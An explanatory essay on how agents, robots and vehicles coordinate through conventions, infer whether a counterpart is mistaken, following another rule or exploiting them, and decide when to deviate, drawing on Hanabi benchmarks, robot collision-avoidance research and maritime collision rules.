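For agents trained by the same method, the problem is close to solved in Hanabi. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) rewards agents for keeping their choices random during training. It proves that with a large enough reward, a simple form of learning reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, so separately trained agents are fully compatible. In tests with neural networks, the method set a new record for separately trained partners in Hanabi. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) puts that record at more than 24 points. But in some games, the method that provides this guarantee can't find the best policy among those that treat equivalent options alike.

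Playing with people is harder because they bring their own conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human-like partners from more than 100,000 two-player games on a Hanabi website. The partners averaged 22.76 points with each other. In this benchmark, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero, so the scores aren't comparable with those from the board game club.

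| Agent | Average score with human-like partners | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a model of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Other-Play's median is well above its average, so most of its games went fairly well while a minority went very badly. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint means only what it literally states. The agent therefore plays reliably with strangers, but it can't pick up a convention that its partner establishes during the game.

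DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games. Later models do better. Hayler and colleagues report that the strongest language-model agents average around 15 points with programmed aids and more lenient scoring, while experienced people score above 20.

Hayler and colleagues also used a much simpler game to show how two such agents can clash in good faith. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name the animal. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or spend 5 points to let Bob see the animal. Without an agreed code for the light, letting Bob see the animal is the best choice. Gemini 3 Pro instead switched the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Each described its reading as the usual or natural one.

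Newer models vary in how often they pay to reveal the animal in this game. Claude Opus 5 never did so at low reasoning effort but did so 74 percent of the time at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11 percent of the time at high effort. An agent that treats its own convention as natural will tend to see a different one as a violation.

Telling both agents to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace raised Grok 4.1 Fast's average score, when it played with a copy of itself, from −0.75 points to the safe 5. But the instruction also suppressed useful conventions. In a similar ten-round game, where partners have time to establish a code, the same model's average fell from 95.8 to 50 points.

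One of their games closely resembles the narrow passage. They based it on a 2024 video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to yield to the other. Such caution works with assertive human drivers but deadlocks two copies of the same software. In the game, two copies of a model try to swap ends of a tunnel with one narrow section, and both can see the result of each turn. Failures were rare, at 0 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast and 2 percent for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 took about nine turns on average and Grok fewer than six. When a failed attempt loses only a turn, two agents can usually sort out their roles by trying again.

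### Inferring the counterpart's type

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating with unfamiliar partners without coordinating beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes a common approach in which the agent starts with a set of types, which are hypotheses about the policy its partner follows. The agent updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule as it watches the partner, and chooses the action with the best expected result given those probabilities. The types can come from experts, data or reinforcement learning, and one project used programs that students had written for an assignment.

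Suppose A and B are delivery robots that often meet at the passage, and A's convention gives priority to whichever is heading north. B is heading south, so it should yield. A considers three types, with invented probabilities:

- A compliant B drives on by mistake in 10 percent of these meetings.
- A B that follows another convention, under which the loaded robot goes first, drives on in 95 percent of them, because it is usually loaded when it heads south.
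- An exploiting B also drives on in 95 percent of them, because A gives way.

The example leaves out a B that can't comply, since a robot with failed brakes could not return for another meeting. If A starts with probabilities of 80 percent for mistakes, 15 percent for a different convention and 5 percent for exploitation, two violations in a row change them to 4, 72 and 24 percent. A can now be fairly sure that B isn't merely making mistakes. But more meetings of the same kind will never help A tell a different convention from exploitation, because B would behave the same way in either case, so the odds between them stay at A's initial 3 to 1.

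Standard type inference also assumes that a partner's type never changes, so a long record of compliance makes a switch slower to detect, as in Wald's test. Mirsky and colleagues describe a remedy similar to CUSUM's, in which the probabilities drift back towards their starting values over time. Suppose A considers only the compliant and exploiting types and never lets the probability of exploitation fall below 1 percent. Three violations in a row then raise it to 90 percent.

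ConvCPD, which Ravula and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a method for detecting when a partner switches type. It records how well each type explains the partner's behaviour at each moment and arranges these likelihoods as an image, with time along one axis. A convolutional neural network, a kind often used to classify images, then searches for the point where the pattern changes. For A, a switch would appear as the compliant type ceasing to fit the partner's behaviour while another type starts to fit it. The method still requires the new type to be in A's set.

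If B's true type is not among those A considers, A may become confident in a wrong one, because Bayes' rule only compares the types A considers. Suppose B drives on in half of all meetings, perhaps whenever it is behind schedule, and A again considers only the compliant and exploiting types. After 20 meetings with ten violations, the evidence favours the compliant type over the exploiting type by about 600 to 1. The compliant type fits badly, since a robot with a 10 percent error rate would commit ten or more violations in 20 meetings only about seven times in a million. But the exploiting type fits even worse, because it almost never yields and B yielded ten times.

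A can guard against this by testing each type on its own, as in the earlier test against a known policy, or by adding a catch-all type. In the example, a catch-all type whose violation rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent would be favoured over the compliant type by about 7,400 to 1. A would still not know what B is doing, but it would know that none of its explanations fits. Mirsky and colleagues describe a further step, in which the agent adapts an existing model to the new partner's behaviour.

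A can identify its counterpart's type correctly and still misjudge how to respond. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pet boarding shop that handles cats in one of two ways. The first pleases 600 of 1,000 owners and the second 500 of 1,000, yet the second works better for both kittens and adult cats. This can happen if the shop mostly used the first on the age group that is easier to please. Similarly, if A mostly waited for nimble vans and mostly signalled to slow lorries, its records could favour waiting even if signalling works better with both.

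### Violations that carry information

Sometimes a partner breaks a convention to communicate something. Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, give the example of a caller to an American emergency line who asks for a pizza. The dispatcher at first thinks it is a wrong number, then realises that the caller can't speak freely and sends the police.

In their formal definition, two parties share a known convention, and the first has private information. The first party's unusual action and the second's response form a self-explaining deviation if three conditions hold:

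1. Given what the first party knows, the two actions together lead to an expected result at least as good as following the convention.
2. The first action is very unlikely under the convention, so the other party will notice it.
3. The second party can work out its response from that action and from what both already know.

They illustrate this with a game in which Alice stands on a balcony and Bob stands beside a lever. The lever either puts out a trampoline or releases a tiger, and only Alice can see which. By convention, she stays put and he leaves the lever alone. If Alice jumps anyway, and Bob trusts her judgment, he should conclude that there is a trampoline and pull the lever. Neither player gains by being the only one to depart from the convention, so learning methods that improve one player's behaviour at a time tend to get stuck. Of two standard methods, one found the solution in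 2 of 20 runs and the other in none of 24. Hayler and colleagues report that language-model agents find it reliably, because the agents can reason about both players' moves together.

Hanabi players call one such move a finesse. The first player gives the third a hint that, by convention, means "play this card", though the card isn't yet playable. The second player sees that the hint would lead the third to misplay unless the second player's own newest card is the one that has to come first, and so plays that card without having seen it. The third player's card is then playable.

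Hu and colleagues selected 200 situations in which a finesse would have worked. An agent that imitated human play made no finesses. Adding a search that considered changing only one player's move produced 15, and adding two versions of their method, which searches for pairs of moves, produced 51 and 62. In full games, their method raised the average score from 17.8 to 23.54. Both players must know the same underlying convention and run the same calculation, so these results don't show how well an agent could interpret a stranger.

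At the passage, B might deviate in a way that makes its reason clear. Suppose B stops in the lane just short of the bay and switches on its hazard lights. This violates the convention, which requires B to pull in, but B gains nothing by it because nobody can get through. If B is competent and wants to get past, something A can't see is probably blocking the bay, and A should back out to let B through. If A treated the violation as hostile and refused to move, both would be stuck.

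If B had driven on, A could not draw the same conclusion, even if the bay were blocked. An exploiting B would have done the same, because driving on benefits B whether or not the bay is blocked. A violation is therefore good evidence of hidden information only if a party without such information would gain nothing or lose by it. A violation may also be a mistake. If Alice might have slipped, Bob risks releasing a tiger by pulling the lever.

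### Counterparts that may be adversaries

Ad hoc teamwork mostly excludes exploitation by definition. Mirsky and colleagues allow partners to have their own goals, but only if these don't conflict with the common task. To account for exploitation, A needs a model in which some types of partner have goals that do conflict with it.

A Bayesian game provides one. Chance assigns each player a type, which the others can't see, and each player chooses the best actions given its own type and its beliefs about the others. Xing and colleagues use a version that unfolds over time and in which all players share one reward, but an exploiting type needs its own. A also can't model that type as a fixed policy, because an exploiter adjusts its behaviour to A's, as the exploiting robot in the example did when it drove on only because A gave way.

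Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, train teams in which any member may be an adversary that takes the most damaging actions available. Each agent keeps updating its belief about which of the others are adversaries and acts on that belief. This lets it work closely with likely allies and protect itself from the rest, whereas an agent that always prepares for the worst is equally suspicious of everyone.

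Permanent suspicion can lower A's average score when adversaries are rare. Suppose an open plan earns A 1 point with a sincere partner and loses 10 with an adversary, while a guarded plan earns 0.6 with a sincere partner and 0 with an adversary. If 1 percent of partners are adversaries, the open plan averages 0.89 points and the guarded plan 0.59. If 10 percent are, the open plan averages -0.1 and the guarded plan 0.54.

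An adversary can cooperate while little is at stake to lower A's suspicion, then violate the convention when doing so benefits it most. A good record in low-stakes encounters is therefore weak evidence about high-stakes ones. A can limit the damage by keeping a minimum level of suspicion and by not letting trust reduce safety margins such as its stopping distance.

A can also require a safety guarantee before it uses a policy. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose neighbours may be cautious or reckless. The method picks the type that best explains each partner's recorded behaviour, then estimates how often each candidate policy would lead to undesirable outcomes such as collisions. It returns a policy only if that policy meets the safety limits with a chosen level of confidence. But the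 calculation assumes that partners behave the same way whatever policy the robot adopts, which might be true of a reckless neighbour but would not be true of an exploiter.

### Sincere disagreement and changing conventions

Two parties can both want to cooperate and still disagree about what cooperation requires. Suppose A, a loaded lorry, loses 3 units by waiting and B, a car, loses 1. A may believe that they should minimise their total loss, which means B always waits and loses 1 unit per meeting. B may believe that they should lose equal amounts, which means A waits in one meeting out of four and B in the other three, so that each loses 0.75 units per meeting on average. The total loss is higher under B's rule, at 1.5 units per meeting, but neither rule is unreasonable. If each follows its own rule, each will see the other break that rule in a quarter of their meetings.

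*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies situations of this kind, in which several cooperative outcomes exist and the parties rank them differently. Learning methods that cooperate well when there is one obvious cooperative outcome can fail here, because each agent learns to uphold a different one. The paper tests agents that accept more than one norm and can adopt their partner's. This increased cooperation considerably, but a tradeoff remained, because the more norms an agent accepts, the easier it is for a partner to insist on the one that suits it best. For example, if the lorry is willing to follow either rule, a selfish car will always claim to believe in equal burdens.

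A convention can also change while A continues to follow the old one. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), language-model agents met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, yet the populations settled on a single name. The researchers then added committed agents, which always used a different name. Once this minority was large enough, everyone else switched to its name. How large it had to be depended on the model and on which name the population had already adopted. The same thing happened in the single run described earlier, in which six committed agents changed the convention of a group of 24.

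Agents in a naming game lose nothing by switching to a new convention, because any shared name is as good as another, but in Chicken the new convention may favour the minority that pushes for it. If a company's delivery robots never yielded, others might learn to give way to them, and the exploitation would become the local convention. No experiment described here tests this, but it would only require the others to adapt to the partners they meet.

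A should look at how other robots treat each other to tell whether the convention has changed. If unrelated robots now follow the new pattern among themselves, and each yields when the pattern requires it, A is following an outdated convention. If only B's fleet benefits, A may still have to give way to avoid a crash, but it has no reason to regard the pattern as fair or to follow it with anyone else.

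### Observations that separate the explanations

A can learn more from a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour than from another meeting of the usual kind.

| Observation | Late or mistaken | Unable to comply | Different convention | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains over many meetings | Neither, on balance | Neither, on balance | B in some roles, A in others | B |
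| What B does when a violation would not pay | Makes mistakes as before | Still can't comply | Keeps to its own rule | Usually complies |
| How B reacts to an early signal | Usually corrects itself | Can't change course, but may signal back | May signal back and carry on | Carries on if it expects A to yield |

An agent can often learn who gains from its counterpart's violations by watching what happens when their roles change. In the example of the two delivery robots, A's probabilities after B's two violations were 4 percent for mistakes, 72 percent for the other convention and 24 percent for exploitation. Suppose they meet again with B heading north and empty and A heading south and loaded. A's convention now gives B priority, but the rule that the loaded robot goes first requires B to yield. Suppose also that B would yield 95 percent of the time if it follows that rule, 5 percent if it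 follows A's convention and 2 percent if it is exploiting A. If B yields, the probability that it follows the other convention rises to 99 percent. If B takes its priority, the probability of exploitation rises to 75 percent. The test requires no sacrifice from A, which only has to follow its own convention and watch.

An exploiter can't easily fake this evidence. To pass as a follower of the other convention, B would have to give way whenever that convention requires it, and would lose much of what it gained by driving on. But if the other convention favours B in nearly every meeting, B can follow it faithfully and still come out ahead. In that case, the evidence of who gains doesn't show whether B is sincere or chose the rule because it was convenient. Stastny and colleagues identify this problem.

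If the roles never change, A can make the violation unprofitable. At low speed and with plenty of room to stop, A might halt in the lane where B can't get past. B then gains nothing by driving on, so an exploiter has a reason to use the bay. Suppose an exploiter uses it 70 percent of the time, a compliant B 90 percent, and a B that believes it has priority 10 percent. If B uses the bay, the probability of exploitation rises from 24 to 60 percent. If B stays where it is, the probability that it follows the other convention rises from 72 to 89 percent. This test delays both robots, and an exploiter may hold out, hoping A gives in first. On a fast road, where neither could be sure of stopping, the test would be reckless.

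A signal is easier to try, but it mainly identifies mistakes. If B has not noticed A, a horn or flashing lights will often make it brake. If B carries on, it may believe that it has priority or be counting on A to stop, and the horn alone doesn't show which. A signal can put pressure on an exploiter only if the exploiter believes that A might not yield. A question is more informative when both parties can answer it. Mirsky and colleagues describe agents that ask partners about their goals, and others that choose actions partly to reveal a partner's type. A robot that replies "loaded goes first" has at least given A a rule to check at later meetings.

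All of these methods are harder to use when A and B are strangers who will meet only once. A has no record of who gains and no chance to see the roles reversed. A can still signal early, while there is room to respond, and use what it knows about similar vehicles. A record shared between robots would let A check how B has behaved towards others, but A would have to trust the robots that supplied it.

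## Deciding when to deviate

A may have to act before it knows what B is doing, so it needs a rule for choosing an action based only on a probability. The rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The threshold for one encounter

A can hold its course or deviate, and B can yield or not. If A holds and B yields, the convention has worked and the cost is zero. The other outcomes cost C, d and m:

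| | B does not yield | B yields after all |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its course** | C | 0 |
| **A deviates** | d | m |

If p is the probability that B has abandoned the convention, holding costs pC on average and deviating costs pd + (1 − p)m. Deviating is cheaper when

p > m / (C − d + m).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. The harm of a needless deviation is m and the benefit of a necessary one is C − d, so the threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. Medicine has long had the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model, which gives the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating.

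Suppose a crash is a loss of 1,000 units and a deviation that B's behaviour made necessary is a loss of 10. A needless deviation is also a loss of 10, plus the risk of hitting B as it makes a late attempt to yield. If A stops in the lane, that risk might be 5 percent, so m is 10 + 50 = 60 and the threshold is 60/1,050, or about 6 percent. If A turns into the passing bay, where B may also be heading, the risk might be 50 percent, so m is 10 + 500 = 510 and the threshold is 510/1,500, or 34 percent.

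In the earlier sensor example, A starts with a 5 percent probability that B will not comply. One "not yielding" report raises this to 8 percent, four raise it to 25 percent, and five raise it to just over 34 percent. If A had to act immediately, it should stop after one report but turn only after five, because turning does much more harm than stopping if B complies after all. A designer can therefore reduce the evidence A needs by giving it a less harmful way to deviate.

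When C, the harm from a crash, is already large, increasing it further has little effect on the threshold. If a needless deviation causes a crash with probability q, then m is close to qC, and for a large C the threshold is close to q/(1 + q). Raising C from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold for turning only from 34 to 33.4 percent, and the threshold for stopping from 5.7 to 4.9 percent. The second change still affects what A does, because 4.9 percent is below A's starting probability, so A would stop for every driver without waiting for a report. A designer should therefore put more work into estimating q than into estimating C.

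With these figures A would never turn if it could stop, since stopping and turning lead to the same loss when B doesn't yield. But a stationary car may still be in B's way. Suppose stopping leads to a loss of 300 units when B drives on, while turning still leads to a loss of 10. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out a general rule for classifiers that A can also use, which is to take the option with the lowest expected loss. A should then hold its course if the probability that B won't yield is below 8 percent, stop if it is between 8 and 61 percent, and turn if it is higher. It would stop after two bad reports and turn after eight.

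The formula also assumes that p doesn't depend on what A does. That is reasonable for a doctor, whose patient either has the disease or doesn't before treatment begins. But B can change its mind when it sees A slow down. A driver who was about to yield may take this as an invitation to go first, so A should treat later "not yielding" reports as weaker evidence of a violation. If compliant drivers produce these reports 85 percent of the time once A has slowed, instead of 60 percent, each report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.12.

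### The value of waiting

A doesn't usually have to act immediately. Suppose turning is its only alternative to holding its course, it has had five bad reports, and one more report will arrive before it must decide. Turning now has an average loss of 338 units, slightly less than the 344 for holding its course. If A waits, there is a 28 percent chance that the next report is "yielding", which would cut the probability of abandonment to 6 percent and make the turn unnecessary. Otherwise the probability rises to 45 percent and A turns. Waiting therefore lowers the average loss by 117 units, to 221, even though A is already above its threshold.

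A has to stop waiting at the last moment when it can still prevent the collision by acting alone. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that takes half a second to start braking, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, needs 15 metres to stop. If it must stop within 75 metres, it has six seconds to decide. The last moment is different for each manoeuvre, and it is earliest for a signal, because B needs time to notice it and respond while A still has another way out.

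This is an optimal stopping problem with a deadline, and A can solve it by working backwards. At the last moment, A compares holding with deviating, as above. One report earlier, it compares both with the average loss from waiting for the next report, and it repeats this step back to the start. In the next table, turning is still the only deviation, and each second of watching adds 5 units to A's loss because A has to hold back its speed. Below the lower limit A should drive on without waiting, above the upper limit it should turn at once, and in between it should keep watching.

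| Reports still to come | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 92% |
| 2 | 18% | 91% |
| 1 | 25% | 78% |
| 0 | 34% | 34% |

The limits meet at the threshold probability of 34 percent, which is the right threshold only at the last moment. An agent that used it throughout would turn too early, when another look at B might have shown that turning was unnecessary. An agent that always required 78 percent would make a worse mistake. With a probability of 50 percent and no time left, it would hold its course and lose 500 units on average, when turning would lose 260.

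Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove that this narrowing is general. In their model, an observer decides which of two sources is producing a series of observations, and is penalized for errors, delay and missing the deadline. The observer should continue only while the probability that a given source is responsible lies within a range that never widens over time. If the deadline is certain to arrive eventually, the range shrinks to nothing. A fixed threshold is best only when there is no deadline. The proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer, because with a smaller penalty the observer might prefer to let the time run out. A meets this condition because a crash is a serious enough outcome.

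Frazier and Yu also allow the deadline to be random, which suits driving because A may not know how wet the road is or whether B will speed up. If there is a 10 percent chance that watching for one more second will leave A too late to turn, its upper limit with one report to come falls from 78 to 61 percent. The quality of the evidence can also change, since B's intention usually becomes clearer as B gets closer. *Under Pressure* (Camboni and Durandard, 2024) analyses a general stopping problem in which both the time pressure and the speed of learning vary, gradually or abruptly. If the reports are about to become much more informative, A has more reason to wait for them.

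Real systems can deviate too late or too early. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. When it had the right of way, it didn't respond to an aggressive car from a lower-priority lane until that car entered its path. By then the violation was certain, but it was too late to respond safely, which led to several crashes, including one in a roundabout. In another test, an automated vehicle braked because it predicted that a car facing a red light would run the light.

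### Signalling, slowing and half measures

The mildest alternative to abandoning the rule is to signal. Suppose sounding the horn lowers A's payoff by 1 unit and makes three in ten of the drivers who would not otherwise yield brake. Sounding it is then better than driving on in silence whenever p is above 1/300, so A can signal long before it has enough evidence to stop. But if this low threshold leads A to sound its horn at almost everyone, drivers will learn to ignore it, and fewer than three in ten will brake.

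Slowing down mainly gives A more time to decide. If the car in the example slows from 10 to 8 metres per second, its stopping distance falls from 15 to about 10 metres, and it has roughly eight seconds to decide instead of six, enough for two more reports. The drawback is that B may not know what A means, and if B slows down too, neither knows who goes first, as at Sugden's crossroads. A can reduce this ambiguity by slowing early and slightly, while B still has a clear view and has not yet had to commit.

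A can go a step further by keeping to the rule but doing more to avoid the collision, for example by moving over more than usual. This suits open spaces, where each party can move over by any amount. In a narrow passage, moving partway can be worse than moving fully or not at all, because a car that turns halfway into the bay blocks both the bay and the lane. A should grade its response only where the intermediate actions are safe.

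### Sharing the effort of avoidance

Many mobile robots follow a convention that splits the effort of avoiding a collision instead of assigning priority. In optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each robot works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a fixed time. It then finds the smallest change to the pair's relative velocity that would avoid such a collision, makes half of that change, and relies on the other robot to make the other half.

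Suppose two robots are on a collision course and need a combined sideways change of 0.8 metres per second, so each should contribute 0.4. If only one robot does, a change of 0.4 is still needed. At the next step, that robot again makes half of the needed change, leaving 0.2, and then 0.1. As long as the geometry barely changes, 1/2ⁿ of the original conflict remains after n steps, so the robot gets closer to a safe velocity but never quite reaches it.

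At 20 steps a second, halving the remaining velocity change at each step brings it below 1 percent of the original in about a third of a second, so a robot that starts early and can change its velocity quickly will mostly make up for a partner that doesn't do its half. The robot has trouble when it can't change velocity that fast, or when the gap is closing so quickly that the required change grows while the robot is making it. The remainder halves only if the robot starts each calculation from its current velocity. If it starts from the velocity it would prefer with nobody in the way, it makes the same half of the change every time and never makes up the rest.

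The remedy is to estimate the other robot's share of the velocity change needed to avoid a collision. *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) calls this share α, which ranges from 0 to 1. The robot must contribute the remaining 1 − α, and ORCA is the special case in which α is always 0.5. To estimate α, the robot measures how far the other robot's latest velocity change goes in the direction that would resolve the conflict, and compares that with the whole change required.

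Single measurements are noisy, so the robot combines them in a running estimate. The weight of new evidence depends on the expected time to collision. While the other party is far away, the estimate stays near its starting value. As a collision approaches, intermediate values become unstable and the estimate moves towards "cooperating" or "not cooperating". This has much the same effect as Frazier and Yu's shrinking range, since the robot can't remain undecided until the last moment.

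The starting value mattered. In simulated head-on meetings, a robot that began by assuming a very cooperative partner didn't correct itself in time and hit one that ignored it. But two robots that both began by expecting no cooperation also collided, because each took on nearly all the effort and neither corrected its wrong assumption quickly enough. Robots that started by assuming equal shares of the effort avoided the collision in both situations. The second crash is an example of the danger described at the start, in which one party deviates while the other complies.

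Martinez-Baselga and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 to 25 robots and moving obstacles, varying the proportion that cooperated. Robots using their method reached their goals without a collision more often than robots using ORCA or three other planners. But the uncooperative parties moved at no more than three quarters of the robots' top speed, which made them easier to escape. In 33 trials with real robots, three robots shared a six-metre arena with up to three pedestrians, who had no instructions on how to treat the robots. The robots moved aside for people who didn't cooperate and went straight on when people made way.

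The method assumes that nobody is trying to cause a collision. As written, its estimate uses only the size of the other party's change along the relevant line, so it would count a swerve towards the robot as cooperation, just like a swerve away. A monitor that has to handle exploitation would also need to use the direction of the change.

### How much of the effort do people take?

People often do less than half of the work of avoiding a collision with a robot. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 80 participants worked in pairs alongside a robot, in a space 3.5 metres square. The researchers measured each party's responsibility, which is positive if its movements help to avoid a future collision and negative if they make one more direct. At one laboratory, which used a 25-kilogram robot, the robot averaged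 0.03 towards people and people averaged −0.04 towards the robot. At a second, which used a 227-kilogram robot, the figures were 0.18 and 0.02. People may have made more room for the larger robot, but the laboratories also differed in other ways, including the participants' ages.

One tested planner assumed that people and robots would share the effort equally. It performed poorly on several measures, and the researchers think this assumption was partly to blame, particularly with the smaller robot.

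An agent with a low measured share of responsibility may still be willing to cooperate. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) simulates three kinds of robot crossing a crowd of 20 people. A robot that ignored everyone had a responsibility of zero. One that avoided people but could sense only a metre ahead scored about 3 percent, and one that responded from further away scored about 33 percent. An observer could easily mistake the second robot for the first, even though the second would eventually have moved.

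An average can also hide uncertainty about the share. If B is equally likely to make all of the required change or none of it, its average share is a half, but A would be wrong to plan for a half. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) therefore estimates a whole probability distribution. Its model assumes that each driver prefers to speed up towards 10 metres per second. It then changes the drivers' motions just enough to prevent collisions, using a weight for each driver to determine whose motion changes more. The model learned the weights that best reproduced the drivers' behaviour in five minutes of recorded traffic at one intersection.

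In one scene, a car was approaching an intersection where another car had arrived first and was waiting. The distribution had two peaks early on because the approaching car might either speed up or slow down. As that car came nearer, the model assigned it more and more of the responsibility, as expected for the car that arrived second. Such a distribution gives A the probabilities it needs to weigh the consequences of its options, and a change from two peaks to one suggests that B has decided what to do.

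No recording contains the true shares, so Remy and colleagues could only check the motions that the estimated shares implied. Between 9 and 10 percent of the one-second predictions were off by more than a metre, depending on the version of the model. That rose to 49 percent when they assumed that every driver followed their own preference, and fell to 1.3 percent with a model that predicted motion directly, without estimating shares. The shares therefore help explain what drivers do, but predicting motion directly is more accurate. Each estimate also took nearly half a second, which is a long time for an agent that has six seconds to decide.

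*Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses an estimate of this sort to grade its response. The robot learned a cautious policy among simulated pedestrians who ignored it, and an adjustment to that policy among pedestrians who made way. A neural network estimates the probability that each nearby pedestrian responds to the robot. The robot averages these probabilities, giving the most weight to people who are close and straight ahead, and applies the adjustment in proportion to the average.

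The network was 85 percent accurate at judging whether a simulated pedestrian was responding, compared with 72 percent for a Bayesian method, even though the Bayesian method was given each pedestrian's destination. When pedestrians could switch between responding and not responding, the network's accuracy fell to 77 percent. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, its accuracy averaged 73 percent across the two classes, compared with 69 percent for the Bayesian method.

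Better estimates led to better navigation. Averaged over five kinds of crowd, the robot reached its goal in 94.7 percent of runs with the Bayesian estimates, 96.0 percent with the network's, and 97.1 percent when it knew the truth. Mistaken estimates therefore explain only about a quarter of the failures with the network. The robot also took paths 17 percent shorter than with the cautious policy alone. The trials with a physical robot were a narrower test, because Santjoko and colleagues told the robot which people would respond. They also warn that the actions and safety of a blended policy don't necessarily fall between those of the two original policies, as with the half-turned car.

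Their robot starts out cautious and relaxes as it sees cooperation, whereas an agent with priority under a convention starts by trusting its counterpart and becomes cautious when it sees a violation. Starting cautiously is safer among strangers with no shared rule, but where a rule exists, an agent that starts by giving way loses its benefit.

### Does readiness to deviate weaken the convention?

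If B knows that A may stop or turn, B can no longer rely on A to go, and neither can other drivers who meet A. An agent that deviates whenever its own calculation favours deviating could therefore make the convention less reliable for everyone, while making each of its own encounters a little safer for itself.

The figures above support this objection. With a threshold of 6 percent, A stops after a single "not yielding" report, and 60 percent of compliant drivers produce one straight away. A would therefore stop for most of the drivers who were about to yield. Drivers would soon learn to expect this, and some would no longer yield. Turning after five bad reports in a row is less disruptive, but it still affects 8 percent of compliant drivers. The collision between the two pessimistic robots shows what can happen when both parties are too ready to take over.

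A can include part of this harm in m. If A values the harm that each needless stop does to the convention at 100 units, m rises from 60 to 160 and the threshold rises from 6 to 14 percent. A then needs three bad reports before it deviates, and 22 percent of compliant drivers produce three in a row at the start. But most of the harm falls on other drivers, so an agent that counts only its own losses will deviate too often. That is a reason for a regulator or a manufacturer to set the threshold.

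A convention can include a condition for deviating from it. The rule at the passage could be that B yields, but that if B has not slowed to walking pace at a marked line, A stops in the lane and B goes first. A driver who knows this rule can predict what A will do in either case, and A is still following the convention when it stops. A maritime rule already works this way, requiring the ship with priority to manoeuvre if the other ship does too little.

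This reply holds only if both parties can tell when the condition applies. Both can see a line on the road, but B can't observe when A's estimate of the probability of abandonment passes 34 percent, so publishing that threshold wouldn't help B. A visible condition also improves the evidence. With the figures from the earlier marked-line example, two bad reports beyond the line raise the probability of abandonment to 54 percent, and only 4 percent of compliant drivers produce two in a row.

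The convention must also specify what A will do when it deviates. If A might stop, turn or speed up, B learns very little from knowing only that A will deviate. The best choice is a manoeuvre that does no harm if B complies late, which is why the rules for ships restrict turns to port by the vessel with priority. The aviation collision avoidance system ACAS X goes further, using a policy computed entirely in advance.

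Publishing the condition does not prevent exploitation and may make it worse. Under the marked-line rule, B can go first whenever it likes by crossing the line at speed, without the risk it takes in Chicken. Keeping B uncertain, as the mixed strategies of Chicken do, would reduce that temptation but bring back the unpredictability that the published rule was meant to remove. Alternatively, both cars could stop, with B proceeding only after waiting at least as long as it would have in the bay. B would then gain nothing by crossing the line at speed, provided that a driver who has just broken the first part of the rule obeys the second.

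## Ships: when the vessel with priority must manoeuvre

Ships already follow a convention with published conditions for deviating from it. The 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs), which took effect in 1977, give one of two crossing ships priority and require it to keep its course and speed. They also set out when that ship may manoeuvre and when it must. Courts have since had to decide whether ships with priority waited too long to manoeuvre.

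### Which ship has priority

Rule 15 applies to two power-driven vessels on crossing courses that risk a collision. The vessel with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel. It must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. The other is the stand-on vessel. The official text is in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a handbook from NOAA, the US ocean agency. Healy and Sweeney (1992), in *The Starboard Hand Rule Under the 1972 Collision Regulations*, trace the crossing rule to British regulations of 1863, which more than 30 maritime countries had adopted by the end of 1864. Lawyers used to call the stand-on vessel "privileged". Healy and Sweeney object to the word because the stand-on vessel's duty to hold course and speed is as much a burden as keeping clear.

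Under Rule 7, a ship must assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel barely changes, or if there is any doubt about the risk. Similarly, a ship that can't tell whether it is meeting another head-on must assume that it is and turn to starboard, and one that can't tell whether it is overtaking must assume that it is and keep clear. These defaults make it less likely that both ships will claim priority.

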